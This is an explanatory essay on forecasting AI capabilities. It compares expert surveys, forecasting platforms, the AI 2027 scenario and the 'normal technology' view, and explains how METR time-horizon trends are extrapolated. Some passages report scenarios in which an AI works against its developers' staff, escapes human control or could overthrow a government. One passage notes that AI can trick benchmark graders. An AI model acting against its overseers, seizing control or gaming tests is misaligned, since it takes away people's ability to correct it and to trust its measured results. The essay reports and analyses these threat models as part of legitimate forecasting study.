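# Forecasting AI capabilities five to ten years ahead, and what experts' disagreement says about such forecasts

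## The three futures experts forecast for AI, and how a forecast is judged

AI capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, and how likely that is. Survey researchers poll experts, online platforms combine the guesses of hundreds of volunteers, and small research groups extend measured trends or write year-by-year scenarios. Governments, companies and people choosing a career use the results, often for dates five to ten years away. Much of the interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, and in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

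The forecasts differ by decades. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, dated AGI to 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), expected AI able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. The difference between these two events explains some of the gap but not most of it, because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and that is at least as demanding as the AGI in the LEAP question.

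### What the 2030s look like in each future

Slow incremental progress is the least dramatic of the three futures. In this future, people around 2031 work much as they did in 2026, with better software. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert expected that in 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American work hours, use 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. By 2036 the tools have spread further and some occupations have shrunk, but AI still fails at ordinary errands often enough that somebody has to check its work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) includes a camp of commentators whose view fits this future, because they predict modest productivity gains at best. Most people also give this future some probability. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AGI will not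 have arrived by 2100.

In the future where AGI disrupts work, AI does most desk work to a professional standard by about 2031, and employers stop hiring for it. By 2036 whole occupations have disappeared and the political argument is about wages and retraining, while AI research still moves at a speed people can follow. People who warn of large-scale job losses expect some version of this future. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave AGI on average a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That forecast is about dates, not jobs, but anyone who accepts it and doubts that AI progress will become too fast to follow would expect roughly this future. The size of the disruption is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could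 Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10% a year or more in 2050.

The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway superintelligence in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* to criticise those who have taken up his idea. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, its proponents expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and this to quickly produce systems far more capable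 than the ablest humans. They expect the world to change very shortly afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. On this view, superintelligence will probably have existed for a while by 2031, and the open question will be whether people still control it. Some proponents take seriously the possibility of Dyson swarms, huge arrays of solar collectors around the sun, in the mid-2030s.

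Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says the holders of this view include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself thinks a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. By contrast, the futurist Ramez Naam gives a sceptical account of the loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

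### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the runaway future, told as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain aims its models at AI research before anything else. The story tracks the company's AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of progress on algorithms, at the old human speed, that it makes in one week with AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. This raises the multiplier only to about 50, because experiments still have to wait for computing power, but superintelligence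 arrives that December.

To date the later milestones, the authors estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each one to the next, then shortened that time to account for the help they expected from AI. The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when staff find signs that the model is working against them. In one, the company races on, and by mid-2028 people have effectively lost control to a system that is managing the economy very well. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

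Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the opposing view twelve days later. The two computer scientists count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new AI methods, making products, adoption, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across the economy. They expect the transformative effects to take decades. In their forecast, people stay in charge and spend a growing part of their work controlling AI. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They present this forecast as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, which makes it harder to score than a forecast with numbers. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) emphasize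 the long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. The resulting joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree mainly about whether it will come that soon. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team says it expects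 a self-improvement loop to start within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because they think it needs feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed.

A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. The joint essay records a shared expectation that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. Williams recounts that by November 2026 an AI-produced, computer-checked proof had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Mathematics may be a special case, and people steered some of that work. Still, the forecast already looks too cautious, with its date more than two years away.

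### Why the three futures do not form one scale

Slow incremental progress is a claim about pace, work-disrupting AGI is a claim about effects, and runaway superintelligence is a claim about a feedback loop. Because the claims are about different things, a person can combine them in several ways, and they don't form a single scale from slow to fast.

Many sceptics expect AI capabilities to advance quickly but their effects to come slowly. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that there would be no sudden break even if AI could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. He argued that people would still do the work between the tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He cites software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and, by his account, ship products only moderately faster.

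*AI 2027* combines the elements of these futures differently, and the disruption of work is hardly a stage on the way to superintelligence. In its scenario, AI takes some jobs and creates others in late 2026, but mass displacement comes only in 2028, after superintelligence. Someone who expects the loop to start, but not before the 2040s, would make the same forecast for 2036 as people who think the loop is impossible.

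It is therefore better to ask an expert separately how fast AI capability will grow, how quickly the economy will absorb it, and whether AI will speed up AI research than to ask which of the three futures they believe. The answers are likely to point to different futures, even when they come from the same expert.

### What a forecast states, and when it is right

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, such as a 30% chance that something happens by a stated date. A single outcome can rarely show that the number was wrong. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-range forecasting, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Events with a true chance of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, so even this result doesn't prove the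 number wrong, and a sound judgement requires many forecasts.

With many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. About seven in ten of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve, though. Where it rains on a third of days, a person can say "33%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the next day's weather. Scoring rules therefore also reward confident forecasts that turn out to be right. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

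A forecast of when an event will happen gives a probability distribution over dates, which people in the field call a timeline. Its median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median LEAP expert (the middle respondent when the survey team ranks the answers) gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This is a conditional forecast, and the median expert gave its assumption an 80% chance of being true. Someone who held exactly these numbers would put the unconditional chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039. Summarizing the forecast as "experts say 2050" leaves out the condition and the 26-year range from 2039 to 2065, which covers only half the conditional probability.

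The median can also differ from the mode, the single most likely year. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published, their mode was 2027, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but it can arrive very late, so a long tail of later years pulls the median past the mode. Many readers took the 2027 in their title for a median, and the authors later added a note to correct them.

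Until the event happens, forecasters watch benchmarks, which are exams for AI systems with fixed problems and a marking scheme. Both teams behind the joint essay thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, whereas AI 2027 treats some of them as important evidence of how near automated AI research is.

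### Why ten years is harder than one

People who forecast a year ahead soon learn whether they were right and can try again. Ten-year forecasts made since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 cannot be checked until the 2030s, so hardly anyone has a track record at that range for the present kind of AI. Results over about five years are mixed. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel of AI100, a Stanford-based study that reviews the field every five years, concluded that few people had predicted today's AI even five years ago. Kokotajlo did better than most with a 2021 scenario of the years to 2026. His opponents Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that it got the social effects wrong and that Kokotajlo concedes this. One scenario is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI's effects are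 harder to foresee than its capabilities.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a recession from how often recessions have happened, but AGI has never been developed, so they also have no past cases to count. They compare it to other events instead, and the choice of comparison determines much of each forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, but think it departs even further from past cases.

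Small errors in the assumed growth rate become large over a long forecast. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Suppose one forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months, another assumes four, and both assume that their rate will stay constant. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and more than 7,000 after ten.

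A feedback loop makes this worse. Kokotajlo and colleagues could extend straight-line trends to the end of 2026, but from 2027 on, AI in their story speeds up its own development. It takes one year in the story to go from research engineer to superhuman at everything, though they say this might happen five times faster or slower, which means anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They compare forecasting past that point to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player, but continue in order to be concrete. Narayanan and Kapoor stop at a world with AI far more advanced than today's, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

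## Deciding exactly what is being forecast

To score a forecast such as "AGI by 2033", forecasters need resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as AGI and who decides whether it has arrived. Without them, two people may disagree about the date only because they mean different things by AGI, or agree on it despite expecting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates, but that substantial disagreement remains even among people with similar training who look at the same data.

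### Existing, in use, or changing society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once any AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when the effects are big enough to measure in productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

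Outsiders can check some stages more easily than others. Statistical agencies publish figures on employment and productivity, but an AI company may have a new capability for months before anyone else knows. Even the company may struggle to confirm it with laboratory tests. Which stage matters depends on the decision. People writing safety rules need to know when a capability will exist, because a dangerous one can do harm before wide release, while people planning retraining can watch the labour market. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

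### The wording of seven targets

The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 published researchers. LEAP and Metaculus each have their own version of AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) focuses on the Automated Coder, and the later milestones include the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

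| Target | Wording, slightly shortened | Evidence that would settle it | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Trials across physical and mental tasks, with costs | Whether any sample of tasks can stand for "every task" |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Demonstrations in the last occupations to hold out | Whether a machine that nobody has built "could be" built |
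| LEAP's AGI | A commercially available AI beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | More than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists | How to count tasks, and whether the panel is right |
| Metaculus's AGI | A single system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions in many fields, solves programming problems and has general robotic skills | Published results on each test | Whether the test was hard enough and the judges good enough |
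| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's staffing and its records of how much AI speeds up coding | What a company would do in a choice it never has to make |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI can do the work of an AI company's entire research staff | Research that goes on at full speed without human researchers | Whether managers who choose the research goals count as researchers |
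| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | An AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Contests with leading experts in many fields, some on unfamiliar tasks | What "virtually all" leaves out |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges actively try to expose the machine.

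These targets cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest. An AI that outdid every lawyer and scientist but could not control a robot would be AGI by LEAP's definition but not by Metaculus's. Another AI might pass all of Metaculus's tests and still fall well short of doing 90% of the tasks in every office occupation. The targets also differ on cost. An AI that did everything better than people at three times their cost would be within LEAP's cost limit but would not be HLMI.

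The Automated Coder looks like the most concrete of the seven, since it concerns one kind of work at one company, but it is hard to tie to a measurement. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to qualify, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, and Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. People already disagree about the current speedup. The evaluation group METR found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study whose results it considers biased downward, while Anthropic's staff put their own at 4 times in an April 2026 survey.

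Forecasts are also easy to misread because the same term can refer to different levels of capability. In an older survey, HLMI meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues quote the easier definition when they discuss the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour in the 2023 survey, although respondents to that survey were asked about the harder one. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, describes its AGI as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the actual question. When Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field (Top-Expert-Dominating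 AI), whereas many people reserve the word for something far beyond that.

### Who decides, and on what assumptions

Someone has to judge whether the event has happened, and the choice of judge can change the forecast. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The chosen judge may also no longer exist when a ruling is needed. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) relied on a chatbot contest that had stopped running by the time the question closed in 2025, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous".

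LEAP uses a panel vote, so its experts' 80% for AGI before 2100 is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which can differ slightly from the chance that it will exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows how large such a difference can be, using another LEAP question, on whether progress by 2030 will be "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

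LEAP actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its text after the criticism. It had a decent reason to ask about a vote, because researchers can score forecasts of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. titotal suggests asking both questions, the one about probability to learn what experts believe and the one about the vote to score them.

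A forecast's assumptions can matter as much as its judge. Grace and colleagues told people to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for full automation of labour. Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for anything that might happen, and the key factors listed under Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* include American regulation and a war over Taiwan. If governments slow AI down in 2027, an early Metaculus date will be wrong, but nobody will be able to score Lifland and colleagues' forecast, because its condition will not have been met.

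### How much disagreement matching removes

Roughly the same crowd of forecasters can give dates about three years apart when the wording of the target changes. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI, an easier target with no robotics requirement, in September 2027 and a general one in November 2030.

Different groups can also be asked the same question. On LEAP's AGI question, the superforecasters' median was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. By late 2026 the Metaculus estimate was April 2030, roughly two decades earlier than either. Some of that gap must come from Metaculus's different criteria and some from its different crowd, and the LEAP answers were also about half a year older. Measuring how much each contributes would require asking the Metaculus crowd LEAP's question.

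Forecasters can still disagree when they share a definition and a model. In August 2026 the three AI Futures authors gave medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They differed much more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would exist by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across LEAP's identically worded questions, and better definitions will not remove that half.

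### Kokotajlo and Erdil, thirteen years apart

In November 2026 Patel interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought they would.

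The two dates are for different events, since superintelligence depends on what the best AI can do and full automation depends on how much work machines can take over. If full automation includes physical work, superintelligence could exist for years before there were enough robots to do that work, so both men could be right. Kokotajlo's forecast is also conditional. He thinks companies will probably lose control of their AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down", and that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

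Patel also gives Erdil's and Kokotajlo's answers to whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, so they disagree even when they answer the same question. Erdil traces this to differing views on the "software-only singularity", a self-improvement loop that runs on a fixed stock of computing power and fits ten years of progress into perhaps six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident in this. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not, and that it would soon remove present weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data.

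How many of the thirteen years come from the definitions can't be reliably calculated, because the result depends too heavily on which of Erdil's figures is used. Suppose that the chance of the explosion is the same every year until it happens. Erdil's 20% before 2029 then implies a median of about mid-2033, only four or five years after the latest median that Kokotajlo's answer allows, so definitions would account for most of the gap. But in the conversation Erdil actually said 10 to 20% over the next three years, and 10% over three years implies a median of about 2046, later than his date for full automation. It is safer to conclude that the thirteen years don't measure any particular disagreement, and that Erdil and Kokotajlo still differ by at least 30 percentage points about one feedback loop.

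Even those 30 points may partly reflect differences in wording. Erdil's three-year period ends in late 2029, and he was describing an explosion in software alone, while Patel's summary would also cover one that used new chips. If Kokotajlo's figure, taken as 55%, assumes no slowdown, someone who accepts it but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents the explosion should put the overall probability of an explosion at 41%.

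Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he is not forecasting stagnation. He also seems to have shortened his timeline. Patel gave an earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". But that heading was about AGI and the 2040 date is for full automation, so we can't tell from the two dates how much his timeline has shortened.

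### Five questions to ask of any forecast

- What must the AI be able to do, compared with whom, and at what cost?
- Is it enough that the AI exists, or must people be using it, or must its effects be measurable?
- By what date, and is that date a median, a most likely year or something vaguer?
- Who will decide whether it has happened, and on what evidence?
- What does the forecaster assume about government policy, war or a deliberate slowdown?

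Few forecasts meet all five criteria. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This forecast is better than most because the target is definite, the AI only has to exist, the deadline is November 2027 and the assumption about a slowdown is explicit. But it has no judge, and an AI could have that power and never use it, so if the government is still standing when the year is up, people may be unable to agree whether the event happened.

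## Extending a measured capability trend

Once a forecaster has defined the target, the simplest way to estimate when AI will reach it is to fit a line to past measurements of AI capability and extend it. Most people who do this use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this measure has flaws but still consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

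### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. Most of the 228 are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had too few usable times for 29% of the tasks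 and used an expert's figure instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

Next, the AI tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task, and t is the time a person needs for it. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. METR fits α and β to each AI's results. A higher α means a more able AI, and a higher β means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

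At the 50% horizon, p is 0.5, so the odds are even, their logarithm is zero, and log₂ t = α/β. At 80%, the odds are four to one, with a logarithm of 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. For a hypothetical AI with α = 5 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the 50% horizon is about 5.4 hours and the 80% horizon is only 65 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out how large this gap is. Anyone delegating work to an AI will care more about the 80% horizon, or a higher one. But METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

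A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to calculate the doubling time. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the number of doublings per year. A rough estimate needs only two models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. METR's line, which includes the leading models released between those two, gives 131 days.

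### The newest figures, and what happens at the top of the scale

Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fast recent rate.

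The interval is so wide because the tasks had become too easy. METR locates an AI's horizon between the tasks the AI can do and those it can't, so METR needs plenty of both. By early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR released the enlarged task set at the end of January, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the set as nearly saturated.

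In May METR added the last point to its old chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November Kinniment and others at METR published a replacement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its main results, as given in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

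When METR runs out of tasks, it has to use other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it. The judgment may well be right, but it doesn't give forecasters a number they can add to the trend.

Scores can also be too high because an AI saw the problems during training, which researchers call contamination, or found a way to trick the marking program. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and for open-source models it uses only computing providers that retain no data. Its staff check suspicious runs by hand. Public benchmarks can't keep their problems out of training data in this way, so a rising score on an old public test is weaker evidence of progress than a rising time horizon.

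### Extending the line five and ten years

The projected horizon is today's horizon multiplied by 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time). With a seven-month doubling time, there are 60/7 ≈ 8.6 doublings in five years, so the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would grow by a factor of 380. The table also starts from the November result, taking "about a working week" as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. A working year is 2,080 hours.

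| Starting horizon | Doubling time | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | 7 months | 1,200 hours, or 7 months of work | 450,000 hours, or about 220 years |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | 4 months | 100,000 hours, or 49 years | 3.3 billion hours, or 1.6 million years |
| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | 7 months | 15,000 hours, or about 7 years | 5.8 million hours, or 2,800 years |
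| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 4.2 million hours, or 2,000 years | 430 billion hours, or about 210 million years |

Most of the ten-year figures don't describe any known task. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task. Nobody has timed a person on a single task of 49 years, let alone a million years, and it isn't clear that such tasks exist. At most, these figures mean that if the trend held, length would no longer be what limits AI on this kind of task.

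A more useful question is when the line reaches a given length. An 80% horizon of one working year is 9.4 doublings above 3.1 hours. The line reaches it in mid-2029 with a four-month doubling time and in late 2031 with a seven-month one. So two forecasters whose figures for 2031 differ by a factor of more than 80 disagree by only about two and a half years on when the line reaches this threshold.

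The required length matters even less. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from three years to one. A threefold cut is 1.6 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time it brings the forecast forward by about six months. Errors in the measured horizons have a similarly small effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that nobody had completed. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress with a four-month doubling time. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

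### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large an error to expect from this kind of extrapolation. They studied technology costs and assumed that the logarithm of each cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size σ.

A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the drift, and that average is off by about σ/√m. Two errors then build up over the next τ years. New shocks arrive each year, but they partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to τ. The mistake in the drift can't cancel, because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year. After τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance has grown with the square of τ. Adding the two gives

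error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

METR's data run from 2019 to 2026, so m is about 7. The typical error is then 1.07σ after one year, 2.9σ after five and 4.9σ after ten. The ten-year error is about 4.6 times the one-year error. Beyond seven years, the error in the estimated drift contributes more than the new shocks combined.

The formula already gives large errors for long forecasts, and for AI it probably understates them, because it assumes that the drift never changes. After ten years the four-month and seven-month lines are 12.9 doublings apart. For that gap to be one typical error, σ would have to be 2.6 doublings a year. Yearly shocks would then be larger than the seven-month trend's growth of 1.7 doublings a year, and METR's points lie much too close to their line for shocks of that size. Random variation around one steady trend can't account for the gap. People who choose different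 lines disagree about whether the trend has changed.

### Which years to fit

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) already suspected that horizons had begun to double faster in 2024. METR later estimated a doubling time of 196 days, roughly the familiar seven months, for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Over five years, these rates give 9, 14 and 21 doublings. The choice of starting year therefore changes the projected 2031 horizon by a factor of about 2,500, though the data hardly differ.

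The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and it fell to 131 days when METR changed the set. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says this happens when one changes a task set without rigid selection rules.

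A forecaster who believes that the trend changed in 2024 has a good reason to drop the earlier data, but doing so makes the forecast less precise. With two yearly changes instead of seven, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical ten-year error of 7.7σ instead of 4.9σ.

So far the faster trend has held up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which shows no return to the old rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months in April. The recent rate seems the better guess for a forecast to 2028. For 2036, the evidence doesn't justify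 picking one rate, and a forecaster should put some probability on each.

Other task sets help to check this trend. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a doubling time of about five months, but its horizons are almost four times as long as METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* explains that a language model estimated how long the tasks would take a researcher working without AI, whereas METR timed real people and allowed some of them to use AI. This difference can easily shift the level of the horizons. The growth rates are fairly close, which is reassuring.

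### Exponential curves and their rivals

An exponential trend never levels off, but most growth eventually slows, forming an S-shaped curve. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown. Before growth slows, an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

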